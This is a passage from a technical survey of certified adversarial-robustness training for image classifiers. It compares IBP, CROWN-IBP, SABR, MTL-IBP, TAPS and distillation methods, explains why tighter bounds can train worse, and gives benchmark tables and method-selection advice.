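A similar reversal appears without any change of training method. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with IBP for each dataset and radius, then verified it with three bounds. These are the verified errors in percent:

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83 | 7.05 | 8.90 |
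| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37 | 24.17 | 45.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68 | 65.26 | 97.77 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76 | 99.57 | 99.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 23.49 | 36.85 | 44.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75 | 60.83 | 62.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34 | 82.68 | 91.44 |

At 0.3 on MNIST, IBP certifies 89% of the images and the polytope 2%, with the same weights.

The lower line causes this. For a neuron in [−1, 3], CROWN's area rule picks slope 1, and the line $z$ allows outputs down to −1, whereas IBP never allows a ReLU output below 0. Network B showed the same failure with two neurons. The polytope does even worse, probably because its lower line goes below zero at every unstable neuron, while CROWN's does so only where the rule picks slope 1.

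Lyu and colleagues prove that better lines remove the problem. If CROWN uses two constant lines for every neuron, it gives exactly the IBP bound. Replacing any line by one that is at least as tight over the whole interval can only tighten CROWN's final bound. For an unstable neuron, IBP's constants are 0 and $u$. The lower line 0 is just as good, and the chord is never above $u$. So with slope 0 at every unstable neuron,

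$$\underline m_{\text{IBP}}\;\le\;\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\;\le\;\underline m_{\text{CROWN}}.$$

They tested this on a DM-large network trained with IBP for CIFAR-10, at radius 8/255. IBP's verified error was 70.10%. With the default slopes, CROWN-IBP gave 85.66% and linear bound propagation (LBP) gave 100%, with an average margin bound of about −246,000. With slope 0, CROWN-IBP gave 70.01% and LBP gave 70.05%, so both were no longer worse than IBP but improved on it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

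Since the default slopes usually do better on normally trained networks, it is best to compute both bounds for a network of unknown origin.

### Dead neurons

The gain is so small because most neurons in the IBP-trained network are dead, meaning inactive over the whole box. A dead neuron outputs 0 under any of these bounds, so a better line can't tighten its bounds. Dead neurons keep the network's bounds narrow, but they reduce its capacity and block gradients.

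Lyu and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by changing the activation function. A leaky ReLU has a small slope, here 0.01, to the left of zero, so a neuron still responds to negative inputs. Their own function, ParamRamp, also becomes flat to the right of a learned point, where a neuron can be insensitive to its input without outputting zero. These are verified errors in percent on CIFAR-10. They are computed with IBP, except for the CROWN-IBP networks at 2/255 with ordinary ReLU, which use the CROWN-IBP bound. In the ParamRamp rows, the left-hand slope falls from 0.01 to 0 during training.

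| Training | Activation | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ReLU | 55.19 | 70.81 |
| IBP | leaky ReLU | 52.02 | 69.05 |
| IBP | ParamRamp | 47.84 | 67.26 |
| CROWN-IBP | ReLU | 46.03 | 66.94 |
| CROWN-IBP | ParamRamp | 45.74 | 65.19 |

At 2/255, ParamRamp closes most of the nine-point gap between IBP and CROWN-IBP. Dead neurons may therefore account for much of IBP's disadvantage at small radii, although ParamRamp also adds trainable parameters. The leaky ReLU network also supports this explanation. Verifying it with LBP for the hidden layers and a CROWN pass for the margins lowers its error from 52.02% to 47.26%, a far larger drop than on the ReLU network at 8/255.

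None of this explains why IBP wins at large radii. It does so despite dead neurons, which are a drawback of IBP training.

### Over-regularisation

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much at large ε. In their experiment, they measured the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron of a layer. This sum kept growing with CROWN-IBP, but with the polytope loss it began to fall just as the verified error rose.

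The timing fits the conjecture, but the direction of causation is unclear. If the optimiser fails to reduce a difficult loss in a better way, it may shrink the weights instead. The polytope run also estimated its bounds with random projections, which CROWN-IBP did not use, so noise could have contributed.

Later experiments make over-regularisation less plausible as a general explanation. Jovanović and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with different regularisation norms, initialisations, learning rates and optimisers, and IBP still did better. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) suspect that at large radii CROWN bounds regularise the network too little, leaving it with too many unstable neurons to certify.

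### Discontinuity

Jovanović and colleagues looked instead at how each bound changes as the weights change. Take a network that computes $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, with $x$ in [−1, 1] and one trainable parameter $w$. For $w$ between −1 and 1 the true minimum is always 1, and IBP finds it. The pre-activation range is $[w-1,w+1]$, so CROWN's lower slope switches from 0 to 1 as $w$ passes zero:

$$\text{CROWN bound}=\begin{cases}1 & -1\le w\le0,\\ w & 0<w\le1.\end{cases}$$

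The bound drops from 1 to 0 at $w=0$. The gradient is zero to the left of the drop, so it gives gradient descent no information about the drop. In a real network, any unstable neuron can cause such a jump when $u$ passes $|l|$. CROWN-IBP has the same problem because it uses CROWN's lines in its backward pass.

hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. For the difference of two identical neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, its lower limit falls to −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w=1$ both neurons are always active, the terms cancel, and the limit becomes 0. Setting all of CROWN's lower slopes to 0 creates the same kind of jump at $l=0$, so Lyu and colleagues' lines do not make the loss continuous. IBP and Fast-Lin are always continuous.

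The best evidence that jumps are harmful comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP. In one version, they moved both limits of every interval outward by a constant ω before each ReLU. In the other, the shift varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, so the intervals were never wider than in the first version, but their limits jumped as the weights changed. The table gives the average certified accuracy, in percent, of the convolutional MNIST network trained at radius 0.3 with four random seeds. The sawtooth columns are labelled by the number of jumps per unit change in a limit.

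| ω | Constant widening | 1 jump | 100 jumps | 1,000 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 20.1 | 11.3 |

The sawtooth versions are tighter and do better when they have few jumps, but with many large jumps training collapses to 11.3%, the score for always predicting the same digit. Tightness is therefore not all that matters, since jumps can ruin training. However, these jumps are artificial, and the experiment doesn't show that CROWN's jumps are frequent or large enough to do the same.

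### Sensitivity

Fast-Lin is continuous and still trains badly, so discontinuity cannot be the whole explanation. On the one-parameter network above, its bound is $(1+w^2)/2$, which falls to 0.5 at $w=0$ although the true minimum stays at 1. Gradient ascent on this bound needlessly pushes $w$ away from zero in either direction.

Jovanović and colleagues call this kind of problem sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by δ times the gradient and write each output limit as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the limits are piecewise linear. For the others it grows quickly because the denominator of the chord's slope, $u/(u-l)$, depends on the weights. Adding 100 fractions with different denominators can multiply the degree by 100. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 100 outputs, the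 degree can reach 60,000 for CROWN and Fast-Lin and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP.

High-degree functions can have many local optima, and Jovanović and colleagues show an example where gradient descent gets stuck in one with Fast-Lin but reaches a better value with IBP. But the degrees are worst-case limits that ignore the size of the coefficients, so even a polynomial of degree 60,000 can be almost a straight line over one training step.

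Discontinuity and sensitivity explain why IBP comes first, since it is the only one of the five bounds with neither problem, but they don't explain the order of the other four. CROWN-IBP has both problems, yet on CIFAR-10 it beats hBox, which is only discontinuous, and Fast-Lin, which is only sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each effect varies with the setting. They also tried modifying the bounds to remove these problems, but none of the modifications they tried beat IBP. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jump at $u=|l|$ but creates one at $u=0$, and removing that one as well makes the bound much looser. Both versions trained worse than CROWN.

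### Roughness of the loss surface

Lee and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2021, that tighter bounds make the loss surface less smooth. According to Balauca and colleagues, the original definition of non-smoothness is the variation in the loss along the path that training takes. They replace it with Lipschitz continuity, a simpler condition under which the loss can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on such a limit.

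Balauca and colleagues plotted the losses of a small adversarially trained network along the direction of CROWN's gradient. The IBP loss was smooth, while the CROWN and CROWN-IBP losses were jagged. The plot covers only one direction from one set of weights, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that the jaggedness caused the lower accuracy.

Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues' theory assumes Lipschitz continuity, but hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP are all discontinuous. The theory therefore can't account for most of the bounds in the comparison. Roughness still reasonably describes what goes wrong, but it overlaps so much with the previous two explanations that experiments can hardly separate them.

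### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

IBP could not win if its bounds stayed as loose as they are on ordinary networks. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study how training tightens them. They begin with networks that have no activation functions. For two layers and input radius ε, the exact radius of the outputs and the radius from IBP are

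$$|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}|\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|\,\varepsilon.$$

The exact radius is computed by multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values, so paths of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius the *tightness*. It is 1 when IBP is exact and near 0 when the IBP radius is much larger than the exact radius.

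If we remove the ReLUs from Network A and use the weight $w$ on $x_2$ from the section on CROWN-IBP training, the sum of the first two neurons is $2x_1$, which has radius 2. IBP gives a radius of $2+2w$, so the tightness is $1/(1+w)$. It is 0.5 at $w=1$ and rises towards 1 as IBP training shrinks $w$.

For two linear layers, IBP is exact on every box only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. If no weight is zero, the sign of each entry in the product matrix must then equal a sign for its row times a sign for its column. The signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so only 19 of the 100 signs in a 10 by 10 matrix can be chosen freely. A network close to this condition can represent fewer functions, which helps explain the low clean accuracy of IBP-trained classifiers.

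Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of IBP bounds in linear networks at initialisation falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and they find that their results largely carry over to ReLU networks. In their experiments, IBP training raised tightness almost to the point where IBP is exact. Newer methods that use IBP on smaller boxes or give it less weight, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, raised tightness less and performed better. Training methods that did not use IBP barely raised it.

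This explains why IBP succeeds and why it lowers clean accuracy, but not why CROWN fails. CROWN does not need IBP to be tight, so in principle it could certify a network whose weights are far less restricted. Mao and colleagues conclude that high tightness is not generally necessary for robustness.

### Smoothing the loss

If the loss surface is what defeats tighter bounds, smoothing it should help. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at weights θ by its average over random changes to the weights:

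$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[L(\theta+\eta)\big].$$

They prove that this average has no jumps and is infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. It is also Lipschitz continuous if the weights stay bounded. On one small network, a σ of $10^{-6}$ changed little, $5\times10^{-5}$ removed a bad local minimum, and $5\times10^{-4}$ made the loss surface nearly flat.

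The average cannot be computed exactly, so its gradient is estimated in two ways. One of them, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), changes the weights by random amounts in both directions and compares the resulting losses, without differentiating the bound. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for a small convolutional network with 5,200 parameters on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. A complete verifier checked every network, so the results do not depend on which bound suits which network.

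| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | IBP with PGPE | CROWN with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, partly because IBP does three to four points worse than it does with ordinary training. PGPE estimates a gradient for thousands of weights from only 256 samples, and it starts from adversarially trained weights, which may not suit IBP. Ordinary IBP training is still the best of the four at both of the larger radii.

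The other estimate, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. It only doubles the computation, so Balauca and colleagues could train larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 281,000 parameters reached a certified accuracy of 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN alone and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. Most of the improvement over IBP therefore comes from the tighter bound, and the paradox that tighter bounds give worse training results does not appear at this radius and network size.

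At large radii, CROWN did worse than IBP even with smoothing. With networks of the same design, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 29.12% for IBP, and 87.04% on MNIST at 0.3, against 87.71%. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the two results to 29.25% and 88.69%, slightly above IBP, though some of that gain may come from the extra training.

The gains from RGS also cast some doubt on the role of jumps. A gradient contains no information about the height of a nearby jump, so averaging gradients cannot reveal it. Balauca and colleagues also note that RGS doesn't provably follow the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous. The gains may come from averaging out sensitivity or from the added noise. Balauca and colleagues add that other, unknown factors may contribute to the paradox.

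Training with tighter bounds takes a lot of computing time. On the MNIST network with 5,200 parameters, PGPE with CROWN took 3.6 GPU-hours per epoch for 150 epochs. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, CROWN with RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 GPU-hours for 160 epochs, while IBP needed one hour on the same type of card. Plain IBP reached 55.99% at 2/255 with a much larger network of 17.2 million parameters, so the computing time is probably better spent on training a larger network. CROWN still takes too much computation to train a network that large.

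### Setting the mixing weight

CROWN-IBP takes a manageable amount of compute, and the evidence supports the way Zhang and colleagues set its mixing weight β. At small radii, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, β should stay at 1. At large radii, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 and above on MNIST, it should fall to 0 as ε grows during training. None of these studies identifies the radius at which the better schedule changes, so for radii in between it is worth trying both and comparing the networks with the same strong verifier.

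Only part of this rule has been proved. The certified loss is a valid upper bound for every β. When all lower slopes are 0, Lyu and colleagues' theorem also guarantees that the CROWN-IBP margin is never below the IBP margin. In that case, raising β never increases the certified loss of a given network, so the lowest loss that any weights can reach is at β = 1, whatever the radius. With a perfect optimiser, lowering β would therefore not help reach a lower certified loss.

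The evidence for lowering β at large radii is only empirical, but it is consistent. In Balauca and colleagues' tests with a complete verifier, CROWN-IBP at β = 1 certified 70.55% on MNIST at 0.3 and 22.66% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 77.23% and 25.72% for IBP. The advice for small radii is also empirical, and its evidence is less direct because Zhang and colleagues compared β = 1 with plain IBP at 2/255, not with a CROWN-IBP run that ended at β = 0. Theory doesn't explain why IBP training works at large radii either, because the convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues guarantees success only when ε is very small.

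## Comparing CROWN-IBP with later training methods

Since 2023, the ReLU networks with the highest certified accuracy have come from methods such as SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, which minimise a loss that can be lower than the true worst-case loss. These three combine IBP with a PGD attack. They clearly outperform CROWN-IBP at small radii. At large radii they hardly improve on plain IBP, and the published figures for CROWN-IBP understate what it can achieve with careful tuning.

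### Three ways to combine IBP with an attack

The later methods aim for a loss between IBP's overestimate of the worst case and an attack's underestimate.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, trains with IBP on a smaller box inside the full perturbation box of half-width ε. It first uses a PGD attack to search the full box for a point with high loss. It then centres a box of half-width λε on that point, moving the centre inward if necessary to keep the small box inside the full one, and minimises the IBP loss over the small box. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

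On Network A, the attack ends somewhere on the edge $x_1=1$, where the margin is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the small box covers $x_1$ from 0.8 to 1, and IBP gives $m\ge0.3$ on it. The loss is 0.55, compared with 1.70 for IBP on the full box and 0.47 for the true worst case.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the two losses:

$$\alpha_{\text{MTL}}\,L_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\alpha_{\text{MTL}})\,L_{\text{PGD}}.$$

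The coefficient $\alpha_{\text{MTL}}$ is the MTL-IBP weight. At a weight of 0.01, the loss on Network A is 0.49.

TAPS, also from 2023, cuts the network into two parts. IBP carries the input box through the first part, and a PGD attack then searches the resulting box for the worst input to the second part. IBP's overestimate and the attack's underestimate are meant to partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box. On Network A, TAPS does not help if the cut comes after the first layer. IBP's box still includes the impossible point $h_1 = h_2 = 2$, the attack finds it, and the margin is −1.5, as with IBP alone.

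*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compares the computation each method needs per batch. (Yuhao Mao is also first author of the TAPS paper and the IBP tightness study in the previous section.) IBP takes about as long as two ordinary training steps, and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion takes about as long as four. With $M$ attack steps, SABR and MTL-IBP take about as long as $M+2$ training steps, so MTL-IBP with a one-step attack needs less computation than CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. TAPS attacks each class separately, which makes it much slower when there are many classes.

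### Why an unsound loss can produce certifiable networks

An unsound loss cannot lead to false certificates, because the certificates come from a sound verifier that runs after training. However, the trained network may have low certified accuracy.

The risk is worth taking because full IBP training restricts the weights and so lowers clean accuracy, while a small share of IBP in the loss seems enough to make a network verifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained a network purely on PGD examples. Its accuracy under attack was 72.41%, but the complete verifier MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. With MTL-IBP at a weight of only 0.01, accuracy under attack was 67.69% and MN-BaB certified 64.41%.

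The table shows how much of this depends on the verifier. All figures are percentages of the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified with IBP | Certified with CROWN-IBP | Certified with MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
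| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

IBP proves almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, even though the IBP loss was part of its training. The training produces a network with few enough unstable neurons for branch and bound to handle. Between 1.5% and 3.4% of the MTL-IBP network's neurons are unstable. The lower limit is the share that changed state among 50 sampled perturbations, and the upper limit comes from IBP. For the IBP-trained network, the range is 1.0% to 1.3%.

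Reducing the share of IBP in the loss raises both clean and certified accuracy at first. Beyond some point, which depends on the radius, clean accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy collapses. In CTBench, the best MTL-IBP weight was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, and the best λ for SABR was 0.1 and 0.7 at the same radii. The new methods therefore have to be closer to plain IBP at the larger radius, which probably explains why they gain so little there.

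### CTBench: one library and one verifier

Papers in this field often copied their baselines from earlier papers that had used other verifiers, schedules and amounts of tuning. CTBench reimplements the methods in one library, trains the same CNN-7 architecture with each, and verifies every network with IBP, CROWN-IBP and then MN-BaB, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It also corrects batch normalisation errors in earlier code. Some implementations changed the mean and variance more than once per weight update, so the attack and the clean loss were effectively computed on different networks.

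Better tuning helped IBP more than the newer methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 10.4 points in the original papers to 8.4. At 8/255, it shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1. Over three random seeds, the average certified accuracies at 8/255 were 34.99% for IBP, 34.97% for SABR and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6, so the three are tied. MTL-IBP still had much higher clean accuracy than IBP, at 54.28% against 48.51%.

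CTBench is less fair to CROWN-IBP. It uses loss fusion for every dataset, although Shi and colleagues found that this worsens results on CIFAR-10. It also always keeps the mixing weight β at 1, which is a poor choice at radius 8/255. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy of 32.59% at that radius, nearly three points below IBP, reflects these two choices as well as the method.

The choice of complete verifier matters very little. Mao and colleagues ran a second verifier, OVAL, on CIFAR-10 networks, and it disagreed with MN-BaB on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255. The choice of training method also matters less than it appears from the averages, because all the methods tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, the six networks they compared had the same result on about three quarters of the test set, with none certifiably robust on 5,206 images and all six certifiably robust on 2,268.

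### Comparing whole trade-offs

Comparing methods by a single pair of clean and certified accuracies can mislead, because every method has a setting that raises one and lowers the other. CTBench raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from the published 63.24% to 64.41%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.11% to 78.82%.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They searched over the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius, the weight penalties and each method's own settings together. For each method, they ran three searches of 100 training runs on each benchmark.

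Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long, so the search used the certified accuracy from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Only the networks on the resulting front, or a selection where several were nearly identical, were evaluated with α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per image.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. For each method, Kaulen and colleagues picked two networks from the front to compare with earlier results, and the last column shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

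| Benchmark | Method | As published | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
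| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

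CROWN-IBP gains most from retuning at 2/255, where clean accuracy is 4.8 points higher and certified accuracy 7.0 points higher than the original network's. Not all of the gain comes from better settings. The original certified accuracy was computed with the CROWN-IBP bound, and switching from that bound to a complete verifier added 2.3 points on CTBench's CROWN-IBP network. The retuned network also has batch normalisation and a different architecture. It is still more than three points behind SABR and MTL-IBP on both measures, and only those two methods contribute to the combined front at this radius.

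At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, with IBP and CROWN-IBP giving the highest clean accuracy and SABR and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. One IBP network on the front has 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, while the best MTL-IBP network reaches 35.74% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at this radius has risen little since 2021, when Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% with plain IBP. MNIST at 0.3 also looks saturated, since all four methods reach between 93.2% and 94.0% certified accuracy after retuning, with IBP the highest.

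Earlier work had tuned some methods badly on Tiny ImageNet. SABR's certified accuracy is now eight points higher than in CTBench, which had set λ to 0.4, near the value from the literature. The new search chose values of 0.001 to 0.002. For MTL-IBP, the best weight fell from 0.05 to 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed, so an even smaller one might do better. CROWN-IBP is now 8.5 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy.

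The search probably works against the newer methods because it discards networks on the basis of fast bounds, which predict the final result poorly for some methods. Kaulen and colleagues measured how well the ranking by fast bounds agrees with the ranking by complete verification, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the agreement was 0.85 for CROWN-IBP but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP. The search may therefore have discarded some MTL-IBP settings that would have done well under complete verification.

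### Where the published CROWN-IBP figures come from

The published result at 8/255, 46.29% standard accuracy and 33.38% verified accuracy, almost certainly comes from the auto_LiRPA paper by Xu and colleagues, which CTBench credits. That paper reported a verified error of 66.62%, which matches the 33.38%, for a network trained with loss fusion for 2,000 epochs. Kaulen and colleagues credit the result to Zhang and colleagues, but the best network in the original CROWN-IBP paper had a standard error of 54.02% and a verified error of 66.94%, or accuracies of 45.98% and 33.06%.

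At 2/255 it is the other way round. CTBench credits 71.52 / 53.97 to Xu and colleagues, but these figures are exactly 100% minus the errors in the original CROWN-IBP paper, 28.48% and 46.03%. The same is true of its CROWN-IBP figures for MNIST. Its Tiny ImageNet figures, 25.62 / 17.93, do not match the auto_LiRPA paper either, where the best Tiny ImageNet network certified only 15.86%.

The 0.3-point difference at 8/255 is too small to affect any conclusion about the methods. However, the two pairs come from different networks trained with different losses, which matters to anyone who downloads the weights or cites the number as a baseline.

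### What the search found about κ and β

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in each accuracy was due to each setting. The clean-loss weight κ was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP on every benchmark. Recent work had mostly dropped the gradual transition from clean to certified loss and used only the certified loss from the start of the ramp, but the settings selected by the search tended to keep a transition and end it at a much higher κ than in the original papers.

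For the CROWN-IBP network with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, κ starts at 0.85 and the listed final value is 0.746. Some other configurations list a final κ above the starting one, which the search did not allow, so the listed final values are probably multipliers applied to the starting value. That would make the true final κ about 0.63. Either value gives the clean loss more than half of the total weight at the end of training, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried final values of 0 and 0.5.

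The mixing weight β started at 1 in every run, and the search set its final value. At 2/255, β ended at 0.87 or above for the listed networks, and at 1 for the one with the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, it ended at 0.06 or below. This confirms the rule from the previous section with a much larger search than the one used for the original schedules. On Tiny ImageNet, the best final values were between 0.63 and 0.75, so a partial mixture can be best, and tuning β on a new dataset is worthwhile instead of just picking 0 or 1.

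### Tuning on the test set

The retuned figures overstate performance on new images because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the same test set they used to report results. They call this practice clearly problematic but followed it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. CTBench and Shi and colleagues also chose their settings on the test set.

To check the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, then measured the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, the new front was worse than the original for every method. At 8/255, it was worse almost everywhere. They present these comparisons only as plots, without an average loss in points. The smaller training set could also explain part of the gap, if the final networks trained without the validation images.

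Each setting had only one training run during the search, so a setting could reach the front through a lucky run. When the chosen settings were retrained with three seeds, some turned out to be worse than others on both measures. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and smaller differences from earlier results are treated as ties, so SABR and MTL-IBP are tied in certified accuracy at both CIFAR-10 radii. The 3.5-point gap between CROWN-IBP and these two methods at 2/255 is much too large to be an accident of tuning, especially since all the methods had the same search budget and the same advantage from the test set.

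### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The newest methods replace the attack part of the loss with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate an adversarially trained network (the teacher).

AD-CERT, the version by Melis and colleagues, has the same form as MTL-IBP, but it trains the student's output on an attacked image to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unperturbed image. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin. With a teacher, the target margin is finite. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another class 0.09, the best margin between them is $\ln 10\approx2.3$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they do not test that explanation directly.

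*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) proposes CC-DIST, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. The table lists clean / certified accuracy for both methods and the retuned MTL-IBP networks.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT | CC-DIST | MTL-IBP, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
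| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in its own paper, but that paper takes most of its baselines from CTBench. AD-CERT leads the retuned MTL-IBP by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and trails it by 2.5 points on Tiny ImageNet. The distillation methods have not been tuned as thoroughly, so they may also have room to improve. At 2/255, CC-DIST has the same certified accuracy as MTL-IBP and 1.7 points higher clean accuracy.

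Melis and colleagues also ran both distillation methods, CC-DIST and AD-CERT, with the same teacher and settings. CC-DIST certified 59.80% at 2/255, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT. But the settings were those chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's own paper reports 64.60%, so most of the gap probably comes from the settings or the teacher.

The same results include SortNet, a 2022 architecture built so that its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. At 8/255, it has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%. That certified accuracy is more than four points above every ReLU network's in these comparisons, so the near tie at 8/255 is a limit of IBP-based training on standard networks, not of the task. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

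### Choosing a method

For small radii, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10 or 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP is the best starting point when prioritizing certified accuracy, and SABR when prioritizing clean accuracy. Their results on CIFAR-10 are so close that it is reasonable to choose whichever is easier to run. CC-DIST is worth trying when clean accuracy is the priority and there is time to train a teacher first. TAPS takes much longer to train and has no clear advantage at these radii. At 2/255 in CTBench, it took about 31 hours on one L4 graphics card, compared with ten for MTL-IBP, seven for SABR and three for IBP.

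All of this assumes that a complete verifier will check the finished network. If only fast bounds are practical, for example because there are too many images, CROWN-IBP is still a good choice at small radii. With the CROWN-IBP bound, CTBench's CROWN-IBP network certifies 54.86% at 2/255, ten points more than SABR and more than twice as much as MTL-IBP. The gap is smaller with full CROWN, which certified 53.97% for CROWN-IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR when Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings. However, that CROWN-IBP network had a lower clean accuracy, 67% compared with about 80% for the other two.

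For large radii, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 on MNIST, plain IBP with a well-tuned κ is the sensible method to try first. It trains fastest and matches the certified accuracy of every other method except SortNet. MTL-IBP has about three points higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP has no clear advantage at these radii, since its best schedule ends with IBP bounds.

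More of a fixed compute budget should go to tuning than to long verification. At 2/255, the 300 training runs took 96 hours for IBP, 227 for SABR, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP, using one H100 graphics card at a time. Verifying the selected networks took 226 hours for IBP and about 1,590 for SABR. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced SABR's verification to 227 hours and left the front nearly unchanged. Halving the number of training runs also usually approximated the front well, but sometimes the search found important improvements only after three quarters of its runs.

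## Using published pretrained models as certification baselines

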